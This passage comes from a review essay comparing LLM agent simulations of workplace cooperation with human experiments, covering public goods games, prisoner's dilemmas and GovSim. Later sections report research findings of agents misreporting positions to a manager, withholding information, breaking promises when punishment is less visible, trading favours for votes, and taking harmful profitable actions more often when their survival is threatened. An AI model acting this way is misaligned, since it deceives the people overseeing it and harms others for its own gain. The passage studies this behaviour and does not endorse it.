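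People had a limited role in the evaluation. A manager with more than eight years in IT companies drew up an ideal division of work among the 11 worker roles, and the researchers measured how far each simulation departed from it. Reviewers checked a tenth of the completion judgments, and three other experts checked 500 labels for sensitive information in the generated documents. None of these checks compared the agents with real employees. Zhu, Yue and colleagues say that TaskWeave is not a replica of a particular firm. They note that real firms' internal decisions are often inaccessible and that nobody can rerun a firm's year under different conditions.

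The simulation also leaves out most of the reasons employees fail to cooperate. The sample description of a data analyst lists goals such as punctual, high-quality work, but no wage and no ambition that conflicts with a colleague's. Her plans can fail because she loses track of them, but are unlikely to fail because she resents another department. A high completion rate is therefore evidence that the agents can coordinate, but not that they would help one another when doing so would set back their own goals.

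### Simulations for developing theory

A simulated organisation can be useful without copying a real one. *Theorizing with Large Language Models* (Tranchero, Brenninkmeijer and colleagues, 2024) proposes using such simulations to develop management theory. A researcher starts with a theory, builds a small simulation with agents in which it should hold, and then changes the rules to find out where it stops holding. The researcher can also ask the agents for their reasons.

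The streetlight effect is the tendency to search where some information is already available. In an online experiment by Hoelzemann and colleagues, groups of people explored projects of low, medium and high value over several rounds. Groups that knew from the start where a medium-value project was earned less and found the best project less often than groups that started with no information. GPT-4 agents also earned less when they knew where the medium-value project was.

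When Tranchero and colleagues then made the groups larger, the agents were more likely to choose the known project, and they gave explanations that suggested conformity. When agents who chose the same project had to split its reward, they no longer crowded onto one project. Including a small share of agents with different preferences weakened the original effect. A research department makes similar choices when it decides how many people to put on a problem and whether they share the credit.

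The comparison was with an online experiment, not a real organisation. Tranchero and colleagues say that results from AI agents cannot refute a theory and that researchers must test those results on people or in observational data. This is especially important for the conformity explanation, which is based on the agents' own accounts.

### Fixed networks

Most employees deal with the same few colleagues every day. In theory this should help cooperation, because neighbours who cooperate benefit from each other's help. Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014), in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, tested this by placing people on a ring, where each played a prisoner's dilemma with the nearest neighbours on both sides. A player had to cooperate with all neighbours or with none. A player who cooperated gave up 10 points per neighbour, and each neighbour received two, four or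 six times that amount.

The theory predicts that cooperation will last only if this multiple is greater than the number of neighbours. Suppose each player has two neighbours and the multiple is six. A cooperator between two cooperators pays 20 and receives 120, for a gain of 100. A defector at the edge of the cluster, with one cooperating neighbour, pays nothing and gains 60, so players who copy their most successful neighbour will keep cooperating. If the multiple is only two, the cooperator pays 20 and receives 40, for a gain of 20. The defector also gains 20, so the cluster has no advantage.

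People behaved much as predicted. In a laboratory experiment, 109 students played on a ring with two neighbours each and a multiple of six. Cooperation stayed high for 50 rounds when their positions were fixed, but declined when the experimenters reshuffled them every round. In an online experiment with 1,163 people, cooperation stabilised only when the multiple exceeded the number of neighbours. Rand and colleagues point out that most earlier experiments that found no benefit from fixed networks had not met this condition.

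Han, Battu and colleagues (2024) repeated both experiments with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among Large Language Model agents*. The agents read nearly the same instructions as the human players, plus a request to pretend to be human. They played in groups of 8 or 25, and the researchers ran each setting five times. GPT-3.5 cooperated about half the time under every combination of payoffs and neighbours and, unlike people, often alternated between cooperating and defecting. GPT-4 cooperated more in reshuffled groups than on the fixed ring, the reverse of the human result.

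The paper's title slightly overstates its results. On the ring, GPT-4 cooperated more when there were few neighbours and the benefit was large, so it responded to some of the factors that matter to people. In a separate test, Han and colleagues placed single agents among four cooperative neighbours and gradually replaced three of them with defectors. GPT-4 and Claude cooperated at first but had almost stopped by the end. Individual agents can therefore react to their neighbours even when a group of them fails to reproduce the benefit of stable relationships. A company that used such agents to decide whether to keep teams together or rotate staff could choose the wrong policy.

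These models are long out of date, and there is little evidence on whether newer ones do better. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) tested five small open models in games of 100 rounds, partly to learn how agents respond when they know their opponent will change. All five cooperated at different rates from humans in both set-ups, but they too are far weaker than current leading models.

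Human experiments also don't consistently show that fixed networks help cooperation. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* takes its networks from a human experiment in which cooperation settled at a similar level whatever the shape of the network. In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, cooperation among people on fixed networks fell from 69.5 to 42.8 percent over 15 rounds. By contrast, Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011), in *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, found that cooperation stayed high when players could change their connections often, because they dropped defectors and sought out cooperators. Employees can rarely choose their team but can often choose whom to ask for help, a choice that simulations with only fixed or random contact leave out.

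### Rivalry between teams

Managers sometimes set teams against each other in the hope that members of each team will cooperate more. Evidence from people suggests that this can work. In *The origins of human prosociality*, Francois, Fujiwara and van Ypersele (2018) combined survey data with a laboratory experiment and found that trust rose among people whose firms faced more competition, who lived in American states where competition increased, or who moved to more competitive industries. The surveys cover real workers, but they measure generalised trust (trust in people at large) rather than trust in particular colleagues.

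*Outside competition breeds more trust among coworkers* (University of British Columbia, 2018) describes an experiment in which players met a new partner each round, and each had 10 euros to keep or put into a shared pool. The experimenters multiplied the pool by 1.5 and split it equally, so each player got back 0.75 euros for every euro contributed. Contributions declined over the rounds, as they usually do in such games. In the competitive version, a pair received its share only if it contributed at least as much in total as another, randomly chosen pair. Contributions were higher in every round and did not decline, and players later reported more generalised trust.

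The competitive rule changes what a selfish player should do. If everyone else contributes all 10 euros, a player in the ordinary game ends up with 15 euros by contributing and 17.50 by keeping the money. In the competitive game, keeping the money makes the player's pair lose the comparison and leaves the player with only 10 euros, so contributing is better. If nobody else contributes, keeping everything is still best. Competition therefore makes full cooperation a stable outcome, but it is also still stable for nobody to contribute. People may also have felt loyal to their partners, but we cannot infer that from the higher contributions alone.

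Other experiments with different rules got similar results. *Between-group competition, intra-group cooperation and relative performance* lists designs in which winning groups received a prize, earned a better return or took money from the losers, and contributions rose in each. In *Between-group competition and human cooperation*, average earnings also rose, unlike in many experiments with punishment, where the penalties cost more than the extra cooperation was worth. In *Group-Level Selection Increases Cooperation in the Public Goods Game*, Eckel, Fatas and colleagues (2016) removed the lowest-earning groups from the game, which led to very high contributions.

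Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, used LLM agents to test a related theory that repeated dealings and rivalry between groups together produce more cooperation than either does alone. Six agents, all using the same model, played prisoner's dilemmas with the choices labelled "action a" and "action b" in the prompt. In two of the three conditions, the agents formed two teams of three. The last three columns of the table give the share of cooperative choices for each model.

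| Condition | Opponents | Goal in the prompt | Qwen3 | Phi-4 | Cogito |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated dealings | Everyone, no teams | Highest personal score | 22% | 21% | 50% |
| Team rivalry | Other team only | Highest group score | 23% | 13% | 59% |
| Both | Teammates and rivals | Highest group and personal score | 32% | 43% | 55% |

Two of the three models cooperated most when repeated dealings and rivalry were combined. But it is hard to credit rivalry with the increase because, as the table shows, the researchers changed the goal in the prompt along with the structure, and most of the extra cooperation was between teammates. Two teammates earn 6 points together if both cooperate, 5 if only one does and 2 if neither does, so an agent that wants a high group score should cooperate with its team. This largely removes the dilemma, and the agents may just be following instructions.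 Playing only against rivals made Phi-4 less cooperative than having no teams.

Tonini and Galke also measured cooperation in the opening round of each match, when agents did not know whom they faced. Qwen3 and Phi-4 again cooperated most in the combined condition, at 39 and 43 percent, compared with 26 to 29 percent in the other conditions. Favouritism towards known teammates cannot explain this difference, but the wording of the goal could. So could the chance of facing a teammate, since two of an agent's five possible opponents were teammates in the combined condition and none were under team rivalry alone.

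A cleaner experiment would keep the stated goal the same and change only the payoffs, as Francois and colleagues did with people. Tonini and Galke compare their results with those of an earlier experiment in Papua New Guinea, but they did not test human players under their own rules or study a real organisation. They are mainly interested in how AI agents behave.

The effect of competition also depends on whether people compete within their group or against other groups. In *The Effects of Within- and Between-Group Competition on Trust and Trustworthiness*, Liu, Lin and Xin (2014) had acquaintances play an investment game, in which one player entrusts money to another, who decides how much to return. Players entrusted more when competing for rewards, whether within their group or against other groups. But they were less trustworthy when competing within their group than when competing against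 other groups or not competing at all. A bonus for the best team could therefore affect how colleagues treat one another quite differently from a bonus for the best person in each team.

Simulations of individual bonuses have even less research to build on. Economists often model competition for a prize as an all-pay auction, in which everyone pays their bid but only the highest bidder wins, or as a Tullock contest, in which greater effort improves the chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it. Competition for a promotion is similar, since the losers can't recover the effort they put in. According to *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), a review of 15 studies that compared language models with people in strategic games, nobody had yet published such a comparison for either kind of contest.

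## Cooperation in simulated groups compared with human groups

An employee cooperates when she gives something up and her colleagues benefit. She might spend an afternoon on someone else's bug, or share a technique that gave her an advantage in getting promoted. Contributing in the public goods game counts for the same reason. An act is cooperation only if she could have refused, even if refusing would have had bad consequences for her.

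In the log of a simulated office, coordination, obedience and politeness can all look like cooperation. If Maya and Tom agree to use the same file format, they are coordinating, because both gain and neither has a reason to back out. If Raj helps Ines only because their manager ordered it, he is obeying, and the hours he spends are better evidence of the manager's authority than of his willingness to help. If he replies "Happy to help!" and never does the work, he is only being polite. Politeness is especially easy to mistake for cooperation in LLM agents, because companies train assistants to write politely. Researchers should therefore count the hours or tokens agents spend on helping rather than their friendly messages.

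An agent that contributes only because its training made it agreeable still counts as cooperating. Under the rules of the game, it gives something up and the others gain, and the definition does not require a generous motive. But such an agent may be a poor model of a cooperative employee. Someone who helps for her colleagues' sake will stop if the help turns out to be useless, and many people give less when others give nothing. A merely agreeable agent would keep giving in both cases. Researchers can check for this by changing the payoffs or the other players' behaviour and seeing whether contributions change too.

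Post-training seems to add some of this agreeableness. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5 in a public goods game. The instruction-tuned versions gave more in the first round, before they had any moves by other players to respond to.

Other models respond more to the players around them. In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) put GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 in groups of ten. Contributions began at about 55 percent of the agents' wealth and typically fell over ten rounds. One programmed player that always gave everything roughly halted the decline, and two produced a slight rise. Each agent then played a single round with nine strangers, and having played with a generous player earlier made no significant difference to how much it gave.

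Hu and colleagues conclude that the agents complied with a local norm without adopting it. The agents adjusted to their group, which is evidence against blind agreeableness. It is unclear whether people would have done better on the final test, because the experiment had no human players and a conditional cooperator who moves to a new group has no reason to expect it to be as generous as the old one.

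### GovSim, an early test with a shared lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five agents share a natural resource. In the best-known version, they fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose how much to catch, then see one another's catches and talk. The remaining stock doubles, up to the 100-ton limit, and the fishery collapses if the stock falls below 5 tons.

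Five agents can each take 10 tons from a stock of 100 tons indefinitely, because the remaining 50 tons grow back to 100. If one of them takes 20 tons, only 40 remain. These grow to 80, and the sustainable catch falls to 8 tons each.

Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models on the lake and on two equivalent problems, a pasture and a polluted river. The resource lasted 12 months in 53 percent of runs with GPT-4o, 47 percent with Claude 3 Opus and 40 percent with GPT-4 Turbo. With most of the other models, it never lasted that long. Conversation reduced overuse by 21 percent. When a newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents, the resource's survival rate fell from 53 to 33 percent.

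Many of the failures in GovSim look more like poor foresight than selfishness. Even a selfish agent has a reason to hold back if it wants fish next year. Several weak models did much better when the prompt included how much everyone could take before the stock began to shrink. A collapse of the stock is therefore weak evidence of free-riding.

A year later, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam repeated the lake simulation in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025). They ran each of the original models they tested three times, and the same ones succeeded and failed as in the original study. They also wrote a new version in which housemates must remove rubbish before the house becomes unliveable. The mathematics is the same as for the lake, but of the 11 models that played both versions, three always lasted the full year at the lake and eight always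 did so in the house. GPT-4o-mini emptied the lake in the first month but kept the house habitable for all 12 months.

The agents also discussed taking turns in the house, but never at the lake. Curvo and colleagues suggest that the models learned from their training text that people take turns doing chores. A simulated team might therefore look cooperative or greedy depending on whether the researcher describes the work as a chore or an opportunity. People might react to the description too, but neither GovSim study had a human comparison group, so we cannot tell whether the agents react more strongly than people would.

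### Names, visibility and unequal wealth

Comparisons with human experiments began to give more encouraging results in 2025. In *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs*, Sreedhar, Cai and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini agents play one-round public goods games and tried to reproduce three published effects. The agents went one at a time to a separate room, told a moderator how much they would give, and came back to hear the result.

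The first effect is that the game's name influenced how much players gave. In an experiment with 100 people, those who thought they were playing the "Teamwork Game" gave 60 percent of their money on average, and those who thought it was the "Taxation Game" gave 40 percent. The name had a larger effect on the agents in ten simulated games, who gave significantly more than 60 percent in the "Teamwork Game" and less than 40 percent in the "Taxation Game".

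The next test was whether players give more when others can see their contributions. According to a review of 71 human studies, transparency raises contributions by about 6 percentage points. Among the agents, it raised them by 25 points, from 35 to 60 percent. The larger effect may be partly due to how Sreedhar and colleagues made contributions public. They removed the separate room, so agents who chose later could hear what earlier ones had given. The increase may therefore reflect both concern for appearances and copying.

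To test the third effect, the researchers varied how much money the players started with. In the human experiment, people with $80 gave less when the others had $20 and $50 than when everyone had $80, while poorer players gave about the same in equal and mixed groups. Agents with $80 gave 63 percent in equal groups and 44 percent in mixed groups. The poorer agents' contributions fell less, from 39 to 35 percent for those with $20 and from 48 to 42 percent for those with $50. With five games per condition, the study was too small to rule out that these smaller drops were real.

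Sreedhar and colleagues also tested whether the model was only repeating published results. Before a public goods game, they showed the agents sentences taken from an experiment with a different game. Agents that read phrases such as "we are family" gave about 65 percent, while those that read phrases such as "I want to profit" gave about 30 percent. To the researchers' knowledge, nobody had tried these sentences on people in a public goods game, so direct recall is less likely, but there is also no human figure for comparison. A language model could also probably match these phrases to higher or lower giving without a theory of cooperation.

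The researchers then tried less restricted situations, including a classroom with strict deadlines. The simulated students cheated only when they had somewhere private to talk. An office simulation in which every message is public could therefore miss collusion between colleagues.

### Adding parts until the agents behave like people

In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025) looked for the simplest agent that reproduces known results. They started with a GPT-4o agent that summarised what had happened, assessed its situation and made a choice. They added further prompts only when this agent failed.

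The first simulation was based on an experiment about punishment by bystanders. A bystander watches someone with $10 refuse to share it, and can pay $2 to take $6 away from that person. In the human experiment, other players later entrusted more money to bystanders who had punished, and the punishers returned a larger share of it. The simplest agents always punished, so there were no non-punishers to compare them with. Giving the agents personas led some to punish and others not to. The agents entrusted more money to punishers only when they were also prompted to think about what kind of person they were dealing with.

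The next target was a public goods experiment on gossip. Groups of four played six rounds, changing partners each time. Each player had 10 points per round, and the experimenters doubled the contributions and divided them equally. In one version, players could send a note about a group member to that person's next partners. In another, they could also vote to exclude someone for a round. The table gives the average total contribution per player over the six rounds, out of a possible 60 points.

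| Version of the game | People | Agents with personas and thoughts about others | The same agents with a strategy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.5 | 27.4 | 12.5 |
| Gossip | 29.8 | 35.5 | 30.4 |
| Gossip and exclusion | 42.9 | 36.7 | 35.8 |

Without the strategy prompt, the agents contributed more when they could gossip, but adding the option to exclude group members had almost no further effect. Their contributions also failed to decline in the ordinary game. The strategy prompt fixed both problems, and the agents then reproduced five of the six patterns Cross and colleagues were looking for. They did not reproduce the decline in contributions that people show when they can only gossip.

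The prompt that produced the decline in cooperation told agents to "focus on selfishly maximizing your own earnings". It also asked whether they should become more or less cooperative as the rounds progressed, which suggested that they might change course. In human groups, much of the decline seems to come from conditional cooperators who give slightly less than the others. The agents' decline follows a similar curve but may have a different cause.

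The agents' contributions also varied too little. The standard deviation was between 14.8 and 16.5 points for people, depending on the version of the game, and between 4.3 and 6.6 for the agents with the strategy prompt.

Cross and colleagues then used these agents to predict the effect of open discussion before each round, which the original experiment had not tested. With discussion, the agents' average contributions rose from 35.8 to 38.2 points. Discussion could plausibly help, and a company could easily try it, but nobody has yet checked this prediction with human players. The 38.2 figure is not a usable forecast, because people in the original experiment already gave 42.9 points without any discussion.

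### Reward and punishment

Groups that contribute equally can still use quite different means to control free-riders. *Corrupted by Reasoning* is based on a human experiment in which players could choose each round between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and a group that did not. In the simulation, seven agents played 15 rounds with 20 tokens each. Those in the group that allowed rewards and punishments got another 20 tokens to spend on them. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient 1 token, and each token spent on punishment took away 3.

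The best of the four conventional models, Llama 3.3 70B, contributed 18.7 tokens on average, compared with 18.3 for people. Nearly all of its agents also chose the group with sanctions, as people eventually did. The other three models contributed only 13.7 to 14.9 tokens.

Even Llama's agents enforced cooperation differently from people. People punished about five times for every three rewards, while Llama's agents punished about six times for every hundred rewards and GPT-4o's almost never punished. An employer could use Llama's average to predict fairly well whether staff would contribute to a shared project, but the simulation would mislead them about how staff would deal with a colleague who contributed nothing.

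Free-riding describes the o1 models in *Corrupted by Reasoning* well, but not every reasoning model in the study. The o1-mini model gave 5.4 tokens on average, and 69 percent of its contributions were 5 tokens or fewer. The results for o1-preview were similar but came from a single run. The o3-mini model gave between 9.3 and 12.6 tokens, depending on how much reasoning the researchers allowed. At the low and medium reasoning settings, it rarely free-rode and stayed near half the endowment.

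In June 2026, Teo reported a clearer failure to match human behavior when punishment was allowed. The experiment used six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an open model family from 2024, in stable groups of four over ten rounds. In the benchmark human experiments, punishment raised final contributions from about 3 to 15 tokens out of 20. Among the agents, it lowered them at every model size, by 0.3 to 2.3 tokens.

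Part of the reason may be that the agents punished the wrong players. At three of the six model sizes, agents who gave more received more punishment, while the largest model punished low contributors. Some people also punish generous players, often in revenge for earlier penalties, but the agents' punishments showed no sign of revenge. The program also recorded no punishment when it could not read an agent's answer, so free-riders may have faced weaker penalties than the agents intended.

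Teo explains the results with level-k theory, which classifies players by how many steps ahead they reason about others. Suppose each player picks a number from 0 to 100 and tries to match two-thirds of the average. A level-0 player picks around 50 without thinking about the others. A level-1 player expects the others to do this and picks 33, and a level-2 player expects the others to pick 33 and picks 22. On this account, a language model identifies the type of game and keeps playing at the level it associates with that type, whereas people change their expectations as they see what others do.

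The public goods results fit this account fairly well. Human contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round, while the agents' contributions rose slightly on average at every model size. Yet when the experiment specified what the others would give, the largest model behaved much like a human conditional cooperator, giving about 0.5 to 0.7 tokens more for every extra token from the others, depending on the temperature setting. It could therefore give a human-like answer to a hypothetical question without reproducing the human pattern over ten rounds. Contributions did decline among Hu and colleagues' agents, so flat contributions are not a feature of all language models.

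### Permanent and temporary colleagues

In the ring experiment by Rand and colleagues, people kept cooperating when their neighbours stayed the same. Similarly, in the human data used in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (October 2026), people cooperated in 56.1 percent of rounds with a fixed partner and 28.5 percent when partners kept changing.

None of the five models came close to reproducing this difference. Qwen 2.5 cooperated in every round in both conditions, as one would expect of a merely agreeable agent. Gemma's cooperation rate fell only from 93 to 88 percent when partners changed. Llama and Phi cooperated more with changing partners, and Phi's rate rose from 28 to 50 percent.

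An overall average can also be misleading. Phi averaged 39 percent across the two conditions and humans averaged about 42 percent, so a researcher who pooled the data would see a good match and miss that Phi reacted to changing partners in the opposite way from humans.

The comparison has some weaknesses. In games with changing partners, the agent played against an opponent with no memory, whereas the people played against others who remembered earlier rounds. The paper also reports no statistical tests. The agents were instructed to maximise their own points, which makes their very high cooperation more surprising.

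### The leading models of early 2026

Most of these experiments used models that were already old or small when the results came out. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, April 2026) ran a much broader test, comparing 25 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in 38 games. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate an average of about 37 percent of the time in one-round games.

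Better models were not consistently more human-like or more selfish. Among OpenAI's smaller models, cooperation fell from 50.3 percent with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent with GPT-5 Nano, but the full-sized GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 percent of the time. Among Google's Flash models, cooperation rose from 8.3 percent with version 2.0 to 56.8 percent with version 3.

The strongest models reciprocated their partners' behavior. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8 percent of the time after its partner had cooperated and 4.5 percent of the time after its partner had defected. For Gemini 3 Pro, the rates were 77.5 and 2.8 percent. These models therefore passed the check that Qwen 2.5 failed in the experiment with changing partners.

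The simulated groups differed from human groups at the end of the game. When players know which round is the last, they can defect without fear of retaliation, and typically only 10 to 20 percent of people still cooperate. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57 percent of final rounds. Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation rate stayed above 54 percent until the ninth round and then dropped to zero.

Affonso's overall cooperation rates are a poor measure of how generous the best models are compared with people. The nine frontier models played only against programmed opponents, and met each of them once per game. A player that copies its partner cooperates almost all the time with one that always cooperates and almost never with one that always defects, so its average depends heavily on the mix of opponents. The human average comes from people playing one another. Affonso studied the models mainly as agents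 that might negotiate on people's behalf and did not test personality prompts on a large scale, so the results describe the models' default behaviour, which a detailed employee persona might change.

### Why the studies disagree

The effects below are all on one scale so that the favourable and unfavourable studies are easier to compare. Each figure is the change in contributions as a percentage of the endowment or, for the prisoner's dilemma, the change in the percentage of cooperative choices. The figures for gossip and exclusion are for agents with the strategy prompt.

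| Change to the game | People | Agents | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Teamwork Game" instead of "Taxation Game" | +20 | +45, in the first of five rounds | Sreedhar and colleagues |
| Contributions become public | +6 | +25 | Sreedhar and colleagues |
| Players can gossip | +20 | +30 | Cross and colleagues |
| Players who gossip can also exclude someone | +22 | +9 | Cross and colleagues |
| Players can punish, final round | +61 | −12 to −1 | Teo |
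| Fixed instead of changing partners | +28 | −22 to +5 | *Modeling Human Behavior* |

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as success. Sreedhar and colleagues and Cross and colleagues counted a result as a success if the effect went in the right direction and was statistically significant. By that standard, the first four rows are all successes. But a manager usually also needs to know the size of an effect to weigh it against the drawbacks. For example, publishing everyone's contributions might be worth some resentment if it raised contributions by 25 points, but not if it raised them by 6.

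The agents also seem to do best when they can read the change. A language model can infer from a name like "Teamwork Game" what kind of behaviour fits, and the agents overreact to it. Punishment and stable partnerships affect people largely through experience, as they learn over several rounds what happens to those who hold back. The agents reacted to both weakly or in the wrong direction. Exclusion falls in between, since it worked only after the researchers prompted the agents to think about their long-term earnings. This explanation is tentative because the studies also used different models.

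The round being compared also matters. Sreedhar and colleagues mostly studied single rounds, while Teo followed play over ten. Bin Tareaf (August 2026) found in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* that first-round contributions were close to the human average for eight of eleven models, but final contributions were close for none. An agent can match people's first contributions just by giving about half, but to match their final ones it has to react to the others as people do. Even a good match in group averages can hide differences between individuals, as *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* found in a networked prisoner's dilemma.

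The choice of model can determine the result. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Llama 3.3 agents made human-like contributions while contributions among o1-mini agents collapsed, so testing only one of these models would have given a misleading picture. The choice of human experiment also matters. Researchers who want to show that simulation works tend to pick a well-known effect with a clear direction, which is also the kind most likely to appear in a model's training data. Cross and colleagues adjusted their agents until they matched the chosen experiments. This is a sensible way to build a simulation, but those experiments can't then be used to test it independently.

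The timing of an effect can also help show what caused it. In *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) added single sentences about behaviour to agents' descriptions and compared each run with an otherwise identical one. One of their simulations tested whether generosity spreads from person to person. Some of the added sentences changed contributions, but the change could appear in the first period, before the agents had seen what anyone else gave. Generosity could not have spread by then, so the agents must have been responding to the sentence itself. If a simulated office becomes more helpful after a new policy, a researcher can likewise check whether the agents started helping before they had seen a colleague help.

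## Self-interested risk-taking

Suppose an employee in a team of five can skip a safety check, finish early and collect a bonus of 10. Skipping the check creates a 30 percent chance of a fault that costs 40, which the five share equally at 8 each. On average the employee gains 10 − 0.3 × 8 = 7.6. The team as a whole loses 2 on average, because 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −2. Each of the four colleagues, who have no say in the decision, loses 2.4 on average.

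Self-interested risk-taking means taking a chance whose gain goes mainly to oneself and whose possible loss falls partly on colleagues or the employer. It resembles free-riding, except that a free-rider's private gain is certain. A public goods player who keeps a token knows what it is worth and how much the others lose. An employee who skips a check can't be sure of the result, but if skipping it does no harm seven times out of ten, the employee will usually look efficient. Self-interested risk-taking also differs from a taste for gambling, because people who bet their own savings bear the whole loss. Trust involves risk too, but the risk is to the person who trusts and comes from what someone else may do.

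In this example, an employee who skips the check gains 10 − 8 = 2 even if the fault occurs, so fear of losing money is no reason to do the check. Only concern for colleagues or fear of getting caught could be a reason. If the fault cost 100, the employee would pay 20 when it occurred, for a net loss of 10, but would still gain 4 on average by skipping the check. A selfish but cautious person might then do the check. Researchers need both versions to distinguish selfishness from boldness.

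### What a simulation must include

To produce self-interested risk-taking, the program must let the agent choose whether to skip the check, then determine at random whether a fault occurs. If a fault always follows a skipped check, skipping it is ordinary free-riding. The program must also make the other agents bear part of the loss, and the agent must have this information when it decides.

The choice also has to be hidden from colleagues and managers, at least for a while, which creates the problem economists call moral hazard. Finally, the simulation should include some chance of detection, because otherwise it cannot help an employer decide how often to inspect. With a penalty of 20 for anyone caught, the employee's average gain from skipping the check falls to 7.6 − 20p, where p is the chance of getting caught, so the employee loses on average once p passes 38 percent.

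Most simulations of cooperation let an agent's actions cause losses for others, and some also hide those actions. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes a team game in which an agent pays for information that mainly helps the next agent, and the others can barely observe whether it made the effort. This game involves hidden shirking rather than gambling. Simulations usually leave out random losses and random inspections.

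*Language–Action Decoupling* (Zhang, Febbo and Saini, 2026) includes more of these elements in a simulated trading firm. Two traders, both played by Llama 3.3 70B, compete for rank. Each round they receive private market tips that are right 70 percent of the time, which they can share or keep to themselves. The manager sees the positions the traders report but not their actual positions.

The traders hardly ever lied. They misreported in 23 of 1,200 decisions when a false report could gain them nothing, and in only 4 of 1,200 when the manager used the reports to divide the firm's capital. Traders who lied for gain should have lied more often in the second case, although Zhang and colleagues did not establish that lying would have benefited them. Traders withheld useful tips from a colleague somewhat more often. In the version where lying gained nothing, the rate of withholding rose from 1.7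 to 6.1 percent when the firm's founder applied any pressure, but there was no clear increase in the other version. Because misconduct was so rare, an employer cannot learn much from the simulation about what encourages it.

### Breaking a contract for a higher payoff

Agents misbehave far more often when the rules make misconduct openly profitable. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) introduces MoralSim, in which two agents repeatedly play a prisoner's dilemma or a public goods game. The game is described either in neutral terms or as one of three business scenarios. In the first, two partners have contracted to report and pool their earnings, but each can underreport. In the second, two AI companies can train their models on data that violates users' privacy. In the third, two manufacturers can choose a cheap but polluting way to make a household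 cleaner.

In the privacy story, suppose 100 new users are available in a month. If both companies respect privacy, each gets 50. If only one violates it, the violator gets 75 and its rival gets 25. If both violate it, watchdogs notice and the market shrinks to 60, so each company gets 30.

Backmann and colleagues tested nine models against a partner that always cooperated and one that always defected. In half of the set-ups, an agent was eliminated if its payoff fell below a threshold. The two partners, two games, four wordings and the presence or absence of the threshold made 32 combinations. The prompts did not tell the agents to maximise anything. The table gives the average level of cooperation for six of the models, counting partial contributions in the public goods game.

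| Model | Neutral wording | Business stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 33% | 76% |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 68% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34% | 56% |
| o3-mini | 20% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1% | 15% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0% | 8% |

All nine models behaved better when the profitable choice was also plainly wrong, and worse when their survival was at stake. People could plausibly react the same way. But as with cooperation in general, the results depend heavily on which model is used.

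Most models were also more honest towards their partner in the contract story than they were in the two stories where users or the environment bore the harm. Backmann and colleagues suggest this may be because the agents in those two stories were competitors. This would fit Lorè and Heydari's finding that GPT-4 treated friends and rivals for promotion very differently.

MoralSim tests whether agents will do wrong for profit, but it involves no risk of the kind in the safety-check example. The payoffs are fixed, and both agents learn what the other did after every round. The watchdogs always act when both companies violate privacy and never when only one does.

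### Managers, elections and visible punishment

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) adds a manager to a public goods game. Five agents receive 20 tokens each round, and the program multiplies the shared pool by 1.6. Workers see only the total, while the manager sees what each of them gave and can spend tokens to punish or reward them. Each token spent takes 3 tokens from a worker or gives them 3. In most versions the agents elect a manager every five rounds and can send public and private messages. Workers are prompted to maximise their own earnings.

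With no manager and no messages, Grok 3 agents contributed something in 16 percent of cases and Qwen Plus agents never did. With a manager, Grok agents contributed in 100 percent of cases and Qwen agents in 56 to 76 percent. Seyedin and colleagues attribute the increase to enforcement, but the groups with a manager could also exchange messages. Messages without a manager raised contributions to 95 percent of cases for Grok and 62 percent for Qwen, so the threat of punishment may have added little.

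The researchers also varied who could see the punishments, and counted how often agents promised one contribution and made a clearly different one. When everyone saw whom the manager had punished and why, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Grok kept all their promises. When punished agents learned only that they had lost tokens, these models broke 2.0, 2.4 and 4.3 percent of their promises, respectively. DeepSeek V3 broke none in either condition, and Qwen broke about 21 percent in one and 22 percent in the other.

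The manager saw every contribution throughout the experiment, and only the punishments became less visible, so the results don't support Seyedin and colleagues' conclusion that agents cheat when no one is watching. The increases in cheating are also small, and they come from five trials per condition with no estimate of how much the results vary by chance. To test whether agents cheat when they might get away with it, the researchers could have hidden the contributions from the manager and allowed it to inspect a few at random.

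In the elections, agents from five of the six models privately offered favours for votes when the manager's job paid an extra 5 tokens a round, compared with two models when there was no salary. These offers were risky, because the agents kept only 18 percent of the deals that the researchers could trace to the end. Such deals may also harm colleagues if the manager rewards supporters instead of contributors. However, the offers are not clear evidence of corruption, since Claude made many of them and the groups it managed were among the highest earners.

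### A collective-risk game written as code

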